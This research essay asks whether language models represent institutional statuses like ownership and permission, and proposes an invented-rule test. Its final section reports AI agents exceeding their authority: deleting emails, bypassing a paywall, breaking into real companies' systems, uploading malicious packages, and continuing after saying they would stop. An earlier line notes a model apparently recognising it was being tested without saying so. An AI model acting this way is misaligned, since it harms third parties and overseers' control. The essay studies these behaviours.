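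Authority is the foundation closest to an institutional status, and the models separated it more clearly than any other, with a median difference of 0.39 standard deviations. But the foundation concerns respect for authority, not who has it. A model could detect that a post complains about disobedient pupils without representing which punishments a principal may impose.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

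Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an internal state that predicts refusal could easily be mistaken for one that represents harm. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. This showed that the direction could cause refusals, but it did not show that the model had come to treat the requests as harmful.

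Later work has found that the two are largely separate. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal after that point. To compare two directions u and v, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v)

Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found cosines of at most 0.10 in a multilingual model. In that model, information about harm was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers.

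Interventions give less uniform results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models. In OLMo, interventions supported the view that refusal depends on the harm direction. In GPT-OSS, the evidence for this was only correlational. A third model seemed to respond to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of adding a harm direction at a middle layer faded before it reached the output. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a state, because later layers may have undone the change.

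*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested wording and harm separately, which the trade secret study did not attempt. A harm probe on a small model scored 0.98 for harmful requests in neutral words and 0.23 for harmless requests in alarming words. A probe that relied only on alarming words would have produced the opposite pattern. This is some of the clearest evidence that a probe can respond to something beyond the most obvious vocabulary, though it concerns one model and one list of words.

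In these studies, harmfulness is a property of requests, which is different from harm to a person. A request for help with a fraudulent email is harmful before anybody has lost money, while a question about treating a broken leg is harmless even though someone is already hurt. The measurements reflect this difference. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that about 85% of the harm direction lay outside the directions for the five moral foundations. Developers therefore cannot assume that a probe for harmful requests would also detect when a model's own actions would hurt somebody.

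### What sparse autoencoders can miss

An SAE approximates a set of activations by adding up a few feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

In the earlier example with two activations, suppose the constant b is (1, 1) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activity of 5. The feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and adding b gives (4, 5), which matches the activations exactly. Training rewards an SAE for approximating the activations closely and for using few active features. Neither reward depends on whether a feature matches a concept that people use. Frequent topics are likely to get features because representing them reduces the error most, so a rare status such as native title may not get its own feature.

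The passages researchers use to name a feature don't show where it fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Out of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because people who compared texts without knowing their source rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it.

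A feature that seems to detect theft might therefore miss some thefts. One known cause is that a specific feature can take the place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive in a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active. Likewise, a theft feature could stay inactive when the thief is an accountant and the model has a feature for embezzlement. Tian and colleagues also found that features were less reliable on average in SAEs that had more of them, so a larger SAE would not necessarily help.

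Features can also affect a model in ways that their names don't describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined how each feature connects to the rest of the model instead of collecting passages in which it is active. By their test, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were tied to a coherent group of words, though the exact share depends on the thresholds they chose. Other features may have different effects, such as influencing which earlier words the next layer uses. Removing features that had passed the test usually changed the model's score for the associated word much more than removing other features of the same strength.

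Their test also illustrates why wording is a particular problem for SAEs. A feature passes only if the words it favours are similar in spelling as well as meaning. One feature that passed favours "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". Such features are easy to name but tied to particular words. A feature that tracked who owned the bicycle might favour "Ana" in one story and "Ben" in another. It would probably fail the test, even though it would be more useful for judging ownership.

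SAEs have worked better when researchers used labelled examples to choose features. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simpler methods were better than SAEs at steering models towards a given topic. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional parameters, but asking the model to write about the topic still worked better.

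They also found that features chosen because they matched a tag usually influenced the model's output as the tag suggested, even when they hadn't been selected for that effect. This makes it more likely that some of the trade secret features would also affect a model's output. But the tags were topics such as baseball, and a feature that makes a model write about property law might not affect whom it identifies as the owner.

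Some researchers question the reason for using SAEs. The usual reason, which Ceresa and Ceresa rely on, is that a model has more concepts than neurons and therefore mixes some concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for this and that they can understand most neurons directly. If he is right, researchers could look for ownership in a model's neurons, but they would still have to show that a neuron responded to ownership and not to words like "owner".

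### From activations to text

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer have a complete explanation of neural networks as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems it could address more directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

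One reason for the change is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use methods that monitor activations directly. One such method translates activations into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that does this. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first describes activations in ordinary English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to represent that it was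 being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Other tools give single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a "lens" that translates activations at a middle layer into words for the concepts a model represents there. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. If the lens produced "owner" while a model processed text about Ana's bicycle, researchers would have promising activations to study, but they would still not know whether the model had identified the owner.

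Descriptions in full sentences could answer that, but the training that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Suppose the activations carry only the information that Ana paid Ben for a bicycle. The model that writes the description has also learned what usually follows from a payment, so it might write that Ana owns the bicycle. The second model might then reconstruct the activations quite well, because owning and paying often go together. The description would mention ownership even though the original model had not represented it.

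Researchers could test this by changing the description. They could replace "Ana owns the bicycle" with "Ben still owns the bicycle", leave the payment in place, and use the second model to turn the new description into activations. They would then put these activations into the original model. If its output then stated that Ana needed Ben's permission to sell the bicycle, that would be evidence that the change in ownership had affected its inferences about her rights. If it only used the word "owner" more often, the description would probably have captured the wording.

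## Can models apply institutional rules they have never seen?

A model trained on millions of pages about ownership can answer most questions about it by repeating what people usually write, but that doesn't work for a status someone has just made up. Suppose a prompt says that in a village, whoever last rang the church bell may use the only bicycle until sunset. Hardly anything in the training data connects bells with bicycles, so the model has to apply the rule to say who may ride. Familiar wording could even lead it to the wrong answer, because in most stories the person who paid for a bicycle is the one who may ride it.

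Models that have learned how statuses work in general should do nearly as well with invented rules as with familiar ones, while models that have learned only which words go together should do much worse. Existing experiments test parts of this ability, though some of them concern where an object is or what someone believes rather than anyone's status.

### Altered games and made-up statutes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks that models could already do. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in ordinary base 10, but only 38.6% of the time in base 9, where 5 + 4 is written "10". It could usually give the next number in base 9, so it had understood the instructions fairly well. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in programming than base 9.

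Two of the tasks involved rules like those of an institution. In the card game SET, three cards count as a set only because of the game's rules, which require each attribute, such as colour or number, to be the same on all three cards or different on all three. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number to require exactly two of the cards to match. GPT-4 always found the card that completed a set under the normal rule, but did so 61% of the time under the new one. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, barely better than guessing, although GPT-4 always gave the correct starting positions.

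An altered task may also be harder, so reliance on memory may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88% when it was given 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did well on a normal task usually did well on the altered one, which suggests some of their skill carried over. In a related dispute about analogies, critics rearranged the alphabet to make puzzles less familiar. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models could solve the new versions too.

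Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, wrote short statutes using nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and later subsections define those two words in the same way. Alexis is a "portle", which is a type of parkinse, so the subsection that defines a soultratessly does not apply to her. GPT-3 answered that it did.

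GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on the simplest statutes, where guessing would score 50%. Two worked examples raised this to 100%, but even with examples it scored only 81% on the most complex statutes. Nearly all its mistakes were to say that a provision applied when it didn't. It did this 2,204 times across 9,000 questions with nonsense words, or in about half of the cases where no provision applied. These statutes are a purer test than SET because the words had no earlier meaning. However, being a rolang gives Alexis no rights or duties, so it is membership of a category rather than a status like ownership.

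Newer models do far better. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) invented a law on who may join a spacecraft's crew. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from these requirements unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. Eligibility under this law is a status because it determines what an applicant may do.

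In March 2026, GPT-5.4 judged all 68 applicants correctly, compared with 61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three runs, apparently because it treated the exemption for experience as if it also depended on age. A month later, Opus 4.6 scored 67 with the same prompt, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 68. The perfect scores are more convincing because the researchers' company sells software that applies rules without relying on a language model's judgment, which gave them an interest in finding failures.

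Simpson and colleagues also wrote 20 harder cases about an invented insurance policy. In some, the most obvious facts suggested the wrong answer. For example, the policy normally excludes damage that builders cause while reaching a design defect, but a later clause restores this cover for very large projects. Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two settings of GPT-5.4 all got these misleading cases right.

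Three of the four failed a different case, in which a project was large enough for extra cover but an earlier condition had ruled out the claim. GPT-5.4 got it right only when it reasoned before answering. The researchers who wrote the insurance cases are not insurance specialists, and no specialist has checked the expected answers.

The best models of 2026 can therefore apply an unfamiliar rule with several layers of exceptions. But they received each applicant's details, such as age and flight hours, in a list, so they didn't have to find the relevant facts in a story. Applicants also couldn't transfer their eligibility to someone else, as an owner can transfer a bicycle.

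### Following an object through a story

To know who owns a bicycle after three sales, a model has to keep track of changes. The simplest version of this task is to follow an object from place to place. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models short stories in which characters move objects around, then asked where one object ended up. People were right 75% of the time when they typed the answer and 79% when they chose between options. They had at most 40 seconds to read each story, and their accuracy fell as the number of objects and moves grew.

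Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes. Models also did well when the objects had made-up names or were unlikely to be in the place described, so they were not relying only on where such things usually are. The task covers only location, which can change without a change of owner, as when Ben wheels Ana's bicycle from the station to his shed.

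Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a weakness that could matter more for ownership. Their stories describe the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". They examined two models' activations and found that the models marked a removed object as gone without tying the mark to a particular box. This works as long as every instruction is valid. But if the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove it from Box 0 should change nothing. Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would still omit the hat when listing the contents of Box 3. CodeLlama 13B did so in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%.

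Erasing the mark at a single layer brought the object back in 66% of the smaller model's failures and 59% of the larger model's, which is good evidence that the mark caused many of these failures. Both models are old and answered without reasoning first, so current models may not make this mistake.

A void sale has the same structure as removing a hat from the wrong box. If Ben "sells" Carl a bicycle that belongs to Ana, she still owns it. A model that treated sales as these models treated removals might conclude that she no longer owned it. Any test of ownership should therefore include transfers that have no effect.

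Tang and colleagues also found that the models did not keep a running record of every box. At the end of the prompt, probes identified the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but located objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The models seemed to collect the relevant information only after the question appeared. Researchers might therefore find no sign of ownership in a model's activations immediately after a sale, even if the model could later name the owner.

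### Swapping activations to test a rule

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a stricter method to find out how a model tracks what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B what Carla believed was in her container, it answered "coffee". A second story reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so the correct answer was the first drink, "tea".

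The researchers suspected that the model first determines which drink to look up, such as the first or second one in the story, and then retrieves its name. They therefore predicted that if they took activations from the second story after the first step and put them into the first story, the model would look up the first drink there, which is beer.

Moving activations from the middle layers did change the output from "coffee" to "beer". Moving activations from later layers, where the model had already retrieved the name of the drink, changed the output to "tea" in all 80 cases.

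"Beer" was not the right answer to either story, so the model can't have copied it from the second run. It must have combined an instruction from one story with the contents of the other, as the two-step account predicted. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Researchers score it by how often the output matches the prediction of a simple causal model, here a short list of steps the language model might follow. Prakash and colleagues used only stories the model already answered correctly, because the method is meant to explain correct answers.

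Carla can believe that a bicycle is hers and be wrong, so a belief is not a status either. But the method could also test whether a model works out a status by applying the rule that creates it.

### A village with an invented status

None of these experiments combines a new status, transfers of it and the rights that come with it. The following test is a proposal that would do so, and its scores are illustrations, not results. In the imaginary village of Hask, every bicycle has a "dorrin", and the prompt gives three rules:

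1. Whoever ties a blue cord to a new bicycle at the village well counts as its dorrin.
2. A dorrin makes someone else the dorrin by giving that person a pebble from the river. Nothing either of them says makes any difference.
3. The gift of a pebble has no effect if the giver slept outside the village the night before.

Rule 1 is a constitutive rule, rule 2 governs transfers and rule 3 is a defeating condition. The prompt also contains the rules that only the dorrin may decide who rides the bicycle on Sundays, and that anyone who rides it then without permission owes the dorrin a loaf of bread.

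Frantz and Siddiki's *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2022) divides such rules into parts, which would help researchers change one part at a time. The parts of a constitutive rule, for example, include the thing it creates, the function that creates that thing and the context in which the rule applies. The Sunday rule is regulative, so it states who may do what and when. The loaf is the penalty for breaking the rule, which the codebook calls the "or else".

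In every basic story, Ben is the dorrin and gives Ana a pebble. He slept either in the village or in the city, which determines whether she becomes the dorrin. He also says either "It's yours now" or "It's still mine". In ordinary life, these words are a good guide to whether somebody has given a thing away, but rule 2 makes them irrelevant in Hask. The four combinations are:

| Where Ben slept | What Ben says | Is Ana the dorrin? | Answer based on wording |
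|---|---|---|---|
| Village | "It's yours now" | Yes | Yes |
| City | "It's still mine" | No | No |
| Village | "It's still mine" | Yes | No |
| City | "It's yours now" | No | Yes |

Suppose there are 400 stories, 100 for each row. A model that relies on the wording will get all 200 stories in the first two rows right and all 200 in the last two wrong, for an overall score of 50%. Guessing also averages 50% overall, but it does so in every row. A model that tracks the status will get all 400 right.

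Researchers can also score minimal pairs, which here are two stories that differ only in where Ben slept. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both stories correctly. A model that relies on wording gives the same answer to both, so it never gets credit.

| | Wording and status agree | Wording and status conflict | All stories | Both stories in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on wording | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
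| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tracks the status | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rows must be the same size, because a model that relied only on wording would score 95% if wording and status agreed in 95% of the stories.

A real model may apply the rules in some stories and rely on wording in the rest. If it applies the rules in a share *s* of the stories, it will score 100% where the rules and the wording agree and *s* where they conflict. Its overall score will be (1 + *s*)/2, so a score of 80% would mean that it had applied the rules in only 60% of the stories.

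### Closing off the shortcuts

A model could still do well by treating "city" as a sign that the answer is no. To prevent this, half of the prompts would reverse rule 3, so that a gift has no effect if the giver slept in the village. The same story would then have opposite answers under the two versions, so a model that used only the story would be right half the time.

Other stories would include irrelevant facts, such as Ana having slept in the city when the rule is about the giver. In another story, Carl might give Eva a pebble for the bicycle without ever having been its dorrin, which is like removing a hat from the wrong box. Ben would remain the dorrin because Carl had nothing to transfer.

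Leaving the rules out of some prompts would also be useful. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group to study the errors models make when they aren't given the definitions. In the Hask test, a model that had not seen the rules could only guess or answer "I don't know". If it scored well above 50%, the stories must contain clues to the answer.

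Researchers should check that a model has understood the rules by asking some easier questions, as Wu and colleagues did. For example, they could ask whether words alone can make someone a dorrin. They should also give the stories to people. People made mistakes in one story in five when following objects between locations, and if they do as badly here, a similar error rate wouldn't show that a model lacks the concept. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 made no mistakes with the spacecraft law, so the best current models would probably pass this part of the test.

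### From the right answer to the right reason

Right answers would show that a model can apply the rules of Hask, but not that it has an internal state for who the dorrin is. To test for such a state, researchers could swap activations between two stories. In the first, Ben gives Ana a pebble after sleeping in the city, so he remains the dorrin. In the second, Dora, the dorrin of another bicycle, gives Carl a pebble after sleeping in the village, so Carl becomes its dorrin.

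The simple causal model needs only one hidden variable, whether the gift is valid. If it is, the dorrin is the person who received the pebble. Otherwise, it is the person who gave it. Suppose researchers have found activations that seem to carry this variable. They move these activations from Dora's story into Ben's and ask who the dorrin of Ben's bicycle is. The gift should now count as valid, but the people are still Ben and Ana, so the causal model predicts "Ana". If moving the activations had no effect, the answer would still be "Ben". If it carried over the answer from Dora's story, the answer would be "Carl".

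If the model answered "Ana" in 170 of 200 such swaps, "Ben" in 20 and "Carl" in 10, the score would be 85%. Researchers would have to choose which activations to move using one set of stories and calculate the score on another, because otherwise they might pick activations that worked by chance. Swaps between two stories with valid gifts should leave the answer unchanged, and moving unrelated activations should rarely produce the predicted answer.

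The activations might carry only where the giver slept. A test with the reversed rule can exclude this possibility. Suppose Dora also slept in the city, but her story has the reversed rule, so her gift is valid. Moving the activations from her story into Ben's will still change the answer to "Ana" if they carry "valid", but will change nothing if they carry only "slept in the city", because Ben slept there too.

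The change should also affect what the people in the story may do and what they owe one another. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, explain why a label alone is not much use. They describe Bob, a software agent whose goal is to get a book. Bob was programmed to use the label "payment" to get one, but not with what payment achieves. It therefore succeeds in a bookshop but fails in a library, where a different status entitles it to a book.

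Researchers would repeat the swap with different questions to test whether a model connects "dorrin" with its consequences. The table lists the answers that follow from the rules.

| Question about Ben's bicycle | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the dorrin? | Ben | Ana |
| Who decides who may ride it on Sunday? | Ben | Ana |
| Carl rides it on Sunday without permission. Whom does he owe a loaf? | Ben | Ana |
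| After a night in the village, Ana gives Eva a pebble. Who is the dorrin now? | Ben | Eva |

The predicted answer to the last question is the least likely to occur by chance. Without the swap, Ana has nothing to transfer, so her gift to Eva is void and Ben remains the dorrin. With the swap, the model should answer that the same gift makes Eva the dorrin, although the text is unchanged. If the outputs matched the predictions in 85% of swaps for the first question but only 10% for the others, the activations would control little beyond how the model uses the word "dorrin".

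A poor result would be harder to interpret. If a model works out the answer only when it reaches the question, as Tang and colleagues found, it may do so separately for each question, and then no single swap would change all four answers. The model could still answer correctly, but it would have no lasting record of who the dorrin is. Models that reason in writing may write "so Ben is still the dorrin" and then read the answer from their own text, so the swaps would be easiest to interpret in models that answer immediately. Researchers would also need access to the activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

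### What each view predicts

On the view that text cannot convey institutional kinds, models have learned only how people use words, so they should have trouble when wording and status conflict. In Ceresa and Ceresa's more specific version, training teaches models to ignore who has the authority to do something, so they should treat Carl's pebble like Ben's, even though only Ben is the dorrin. High scores on these stories would count heavily against that version but would not affect Fenoglio's argument, which concerns whether a model can hold a status.

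One version of the view that text can convey institutional kinds is the conceptual-role view, which holds that a concept consists of its connections to other concepts. On this view, three rules and their consequences should be enough to give a capable model the concept of a dorrin. The view also predicts that the model will carry the swap over to Sundays, loaves and later gifts, because those connections make up the concept. A model that named the right dorrin but got the consequences wrong would count against this view. The argument from reference makes no prediction here, since people can refer to a status without being able to tell who has it.

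If different learners converge on the same concepts, the swaps should work in models with different designs and training data. Past events with cords and pebbles determine who the dorrin is, which determines what follows, so an internal state that tracks who the dorrin is would be an efficient summary of those events. However, a prompt that defines the word already gives every model that summary. A better test of convergence would be to train small models on years of imaginary village records of who tied cords, gave pebbles, rode on Sundays and paid in bread, with no mention of a dorrin or the rules. If Wentworth is right, these models should still develop a state that tracks who the dorrin is.

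### Is it only rule-following?

A sceptic could say that even a perfect score shows only a general ability to follow rules. Rules with the same logical structure could describe a machine with a row of lamps, exactly one of which is lit. Plugging in a blue cord lights the first lamp, and dropping a pebble into a tube moves the light to another lamp, unless the machine was outside the night before. A model that could say which lamp was lit could probably also say who the dorrin was, but nobody would conclude from its answers about lamps that it understood institutions. Researchers should therefore also test models on the lamp version. If a model does equally well on both, its score in Hask is evidence of a general ability to follow rules.

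How much this matters depends on what an institution is. If Guala and Hindriks are right that a status is shorthand for what everyone is to do, a general ability to follow rules may be most of what a model needs. If Searle is right, the model must also grasp that the dorrin's standing depends on acceptance and gives the villagers reasons to act. The machine can help to test this. If everyone forgot how the lamps work, dropping in a pebble would still move the light. But if everyone in Hask stopped following the rules fifty years ago and nobody remembers them, Carl probably doesn't owe anyone a loaf for riding on a Sunday. A model that has learned how institutions differ from machines should answer the two cases differently, even though the prompt never mentions this difference.

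Another test is whether a model recognizes unwritten exceptions. Suppose the children of Hask put on a play about the village. Ben, who really is the dorrin of a bicycle and slept at home, plays a generous farmer and hands Eva a river pebble on stage. The three rules have no exception for plays, so a model that applied them literally would conclude that Eva was now the dorrin. Most people would presumably say that she wasn't, for the same reason that Anscombe's customer in the amateur film owes the grocer nothing. A model that agreed would be using something it had learned about institutions in general, because the rules in the prompt imply the opposite.

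## Do models act on the rights and permissions they recognise?

A model that can name the dorrin of every bicycle in Hask might still hand one to the wrong person if the villagers put it in charge of the shed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of Emily, who asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

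The same model would probably have answered no if someone had asked it whether a request for suggestions gives permission to delete emails. That answer would show that the model can work out what Emily allowed when a question is about permission, but not that it does so when choosing its next action. Similarly, models that rate a word's emotional side well may not mention feelings unprompted.

At least four things could have gone wrong. The agent may have had no representation of the limit on its permission and done what usually comes next when someone tidies an inbox. It may have represented the limit but not used it when choosing what to do. It may have given the task more weight than the limit, for instance because training had rewarded finished jobs. Or it may have taken "look through my inbox" to include clearing it out.

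An agent that missed or misread the limit acted in ignorance, while one that recognised the limit but put the task first disregarded it. An agent that had the information but did not consider it falls between the two.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of conduct by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around restrictions on data, and bypassed limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

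In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic was reporting examples of unintended actions, so these cases don't show how often Claude respects restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs. But most outputs probably involve no restriction to circumvent, so that figure doesn't measure how often the model respects the restrictions it encounters.

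Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). It is also improving its monitoring and plans to report on model behaviour more often, according to News Radio 1410's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

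Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained vote counts from the US state of Georgia, which are normally for sale, without paying and without any human authorising it. The data were publicly available totals, and Claude did not open or change any voter's registration record.

Claude almost certainly recognised that something was blocking its access to the data, because it took steps to get around it. The published details don't show whether it also recognised that doing so was prohibited. It may have treated the barrier as a technical problem. It may have known about the fee without using that information, or decided that completing the task mattered more. Or it may have assumed that anyone could use public vote counts, which would be a mistake about the scope of its authority. To distinguish between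 these explanations, researchers would need to know whether Claude could see the fee, what it wrote in its reasoning, and whether it would have stopped if the user had ruled out paid data.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and Li's team collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task lists specific actions that the user has not authorised but that remain technically possible. The team tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning and with three kinds of agent software.

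The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, software and level of reasoning. Overall, it was almost the same with more reasoning (19.1%) as with less (19.3%), so too little reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. Whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm also made little difference.

In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to resist such attacks. A model trained this way could learn to recognise the typical wording of an attack without learning to check what the user has allowed.

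Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so asking could have prevented some violations. But agents may also have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues tested only what agents did, so we can't tell from their results how many violations came from ignorance of the limits.

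*SudoBench* (2026) varied what models knew about who was giving an instruction and what that person could authorise. It pairs an authorised request with an unauthorised one, and a model passes only if it carries out the first and refuses the second. Without information about authority, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out only the unauthorised request in the remaining 4.6%. These last two rates are close, as one would expect if the models couldn't tell the two requests apart.

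When the models were told both where a request came from and what the permissions covered, they refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. So a lack of information explains many of the original failures. In the remaining 14% of cases, the models may have misread or disregarded the information.

The models still completed only 61–63% of authorised requests. Recognising who had authority made them better at refusing unauthorised requests, but not at completing authorised ones. Labels showing where text came from helped them refuse instructions from sources without authority, but they completed only 58% of the matching authorised requests with these labels. Researchers have to measure both refusals and completed requests, because a model that refused everything would never exceed its authority.

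### Answers and actions in the same model

Few experiments ask a model about permission and also test what it does in a matching task. One small model described earlier carried out a promised task after the person had cancelled it, sometimes after replying that it understood. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find hidden data on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems.

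In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed the record of the run up to various points and asked the model questions. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it was authorised to act. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that the authorisation didn't cover this. But when Anthropic re-ran key moments without asking anything, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

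The model's concessions may overstate what it knew. In the exchange Anthropic published, the second question also covered what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission, which hints at the right answer. Asking the same question about a system the model did have permission to attack would show whether it simply gives in to pressure.

Anthropic also changed the record and measured how often the model went on to interact with the real system.

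| Change to the record | Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% |

The model changed what it did when it received information about authorisation, but not when it received further evidence that the company was real. After the notice, nearly all its remaining activity was reading pages or data. This fits a misreading of scope better than indifference to permission. The model had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and recognised the name. Both are surface cues for authorisation, much as possession is for ownership. Opus 4.7 didn't look further when it found real people's data, although this gave it the kind of reason to do so that Anscombe described.

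Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. At one point in the record, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the added evidence. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the real internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload one.

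Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems were part of the task. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The reminder was in the model's input both times, so missing information can't explain the difference.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had broken into an unrelated organisation's system. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway. It usually either argued that its targets were simulated or narrowed what it was doing, so its actions did not directly contradict its answers. However, it seemed biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated. A separate copy of the model that saw the evidence one piece at a time took 66% of it as a sign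 of the real internet, compared with 31% during the original run.

The misleading instructions and accidental internet access make these incidents unusual. But in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the testers deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

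### Telling ignorance from disregard

A model's answers to later questions are unreliable evidence of what it knew when it acted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. A model's activations just before it acts would be better evidence.

Researchers could give an agent pairs of tasks that differ only in whether Ben allows it to delete his files or only to read them. They could then intervene on the internal state that differs between the two tasks and test whether the agent's actions change as well as its answers. The table shows the results expected under each possible cause when the agent deletes files that it may only read. These expectations are inferences, not results.

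| Cause | State just before the agent acts | What would change the action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
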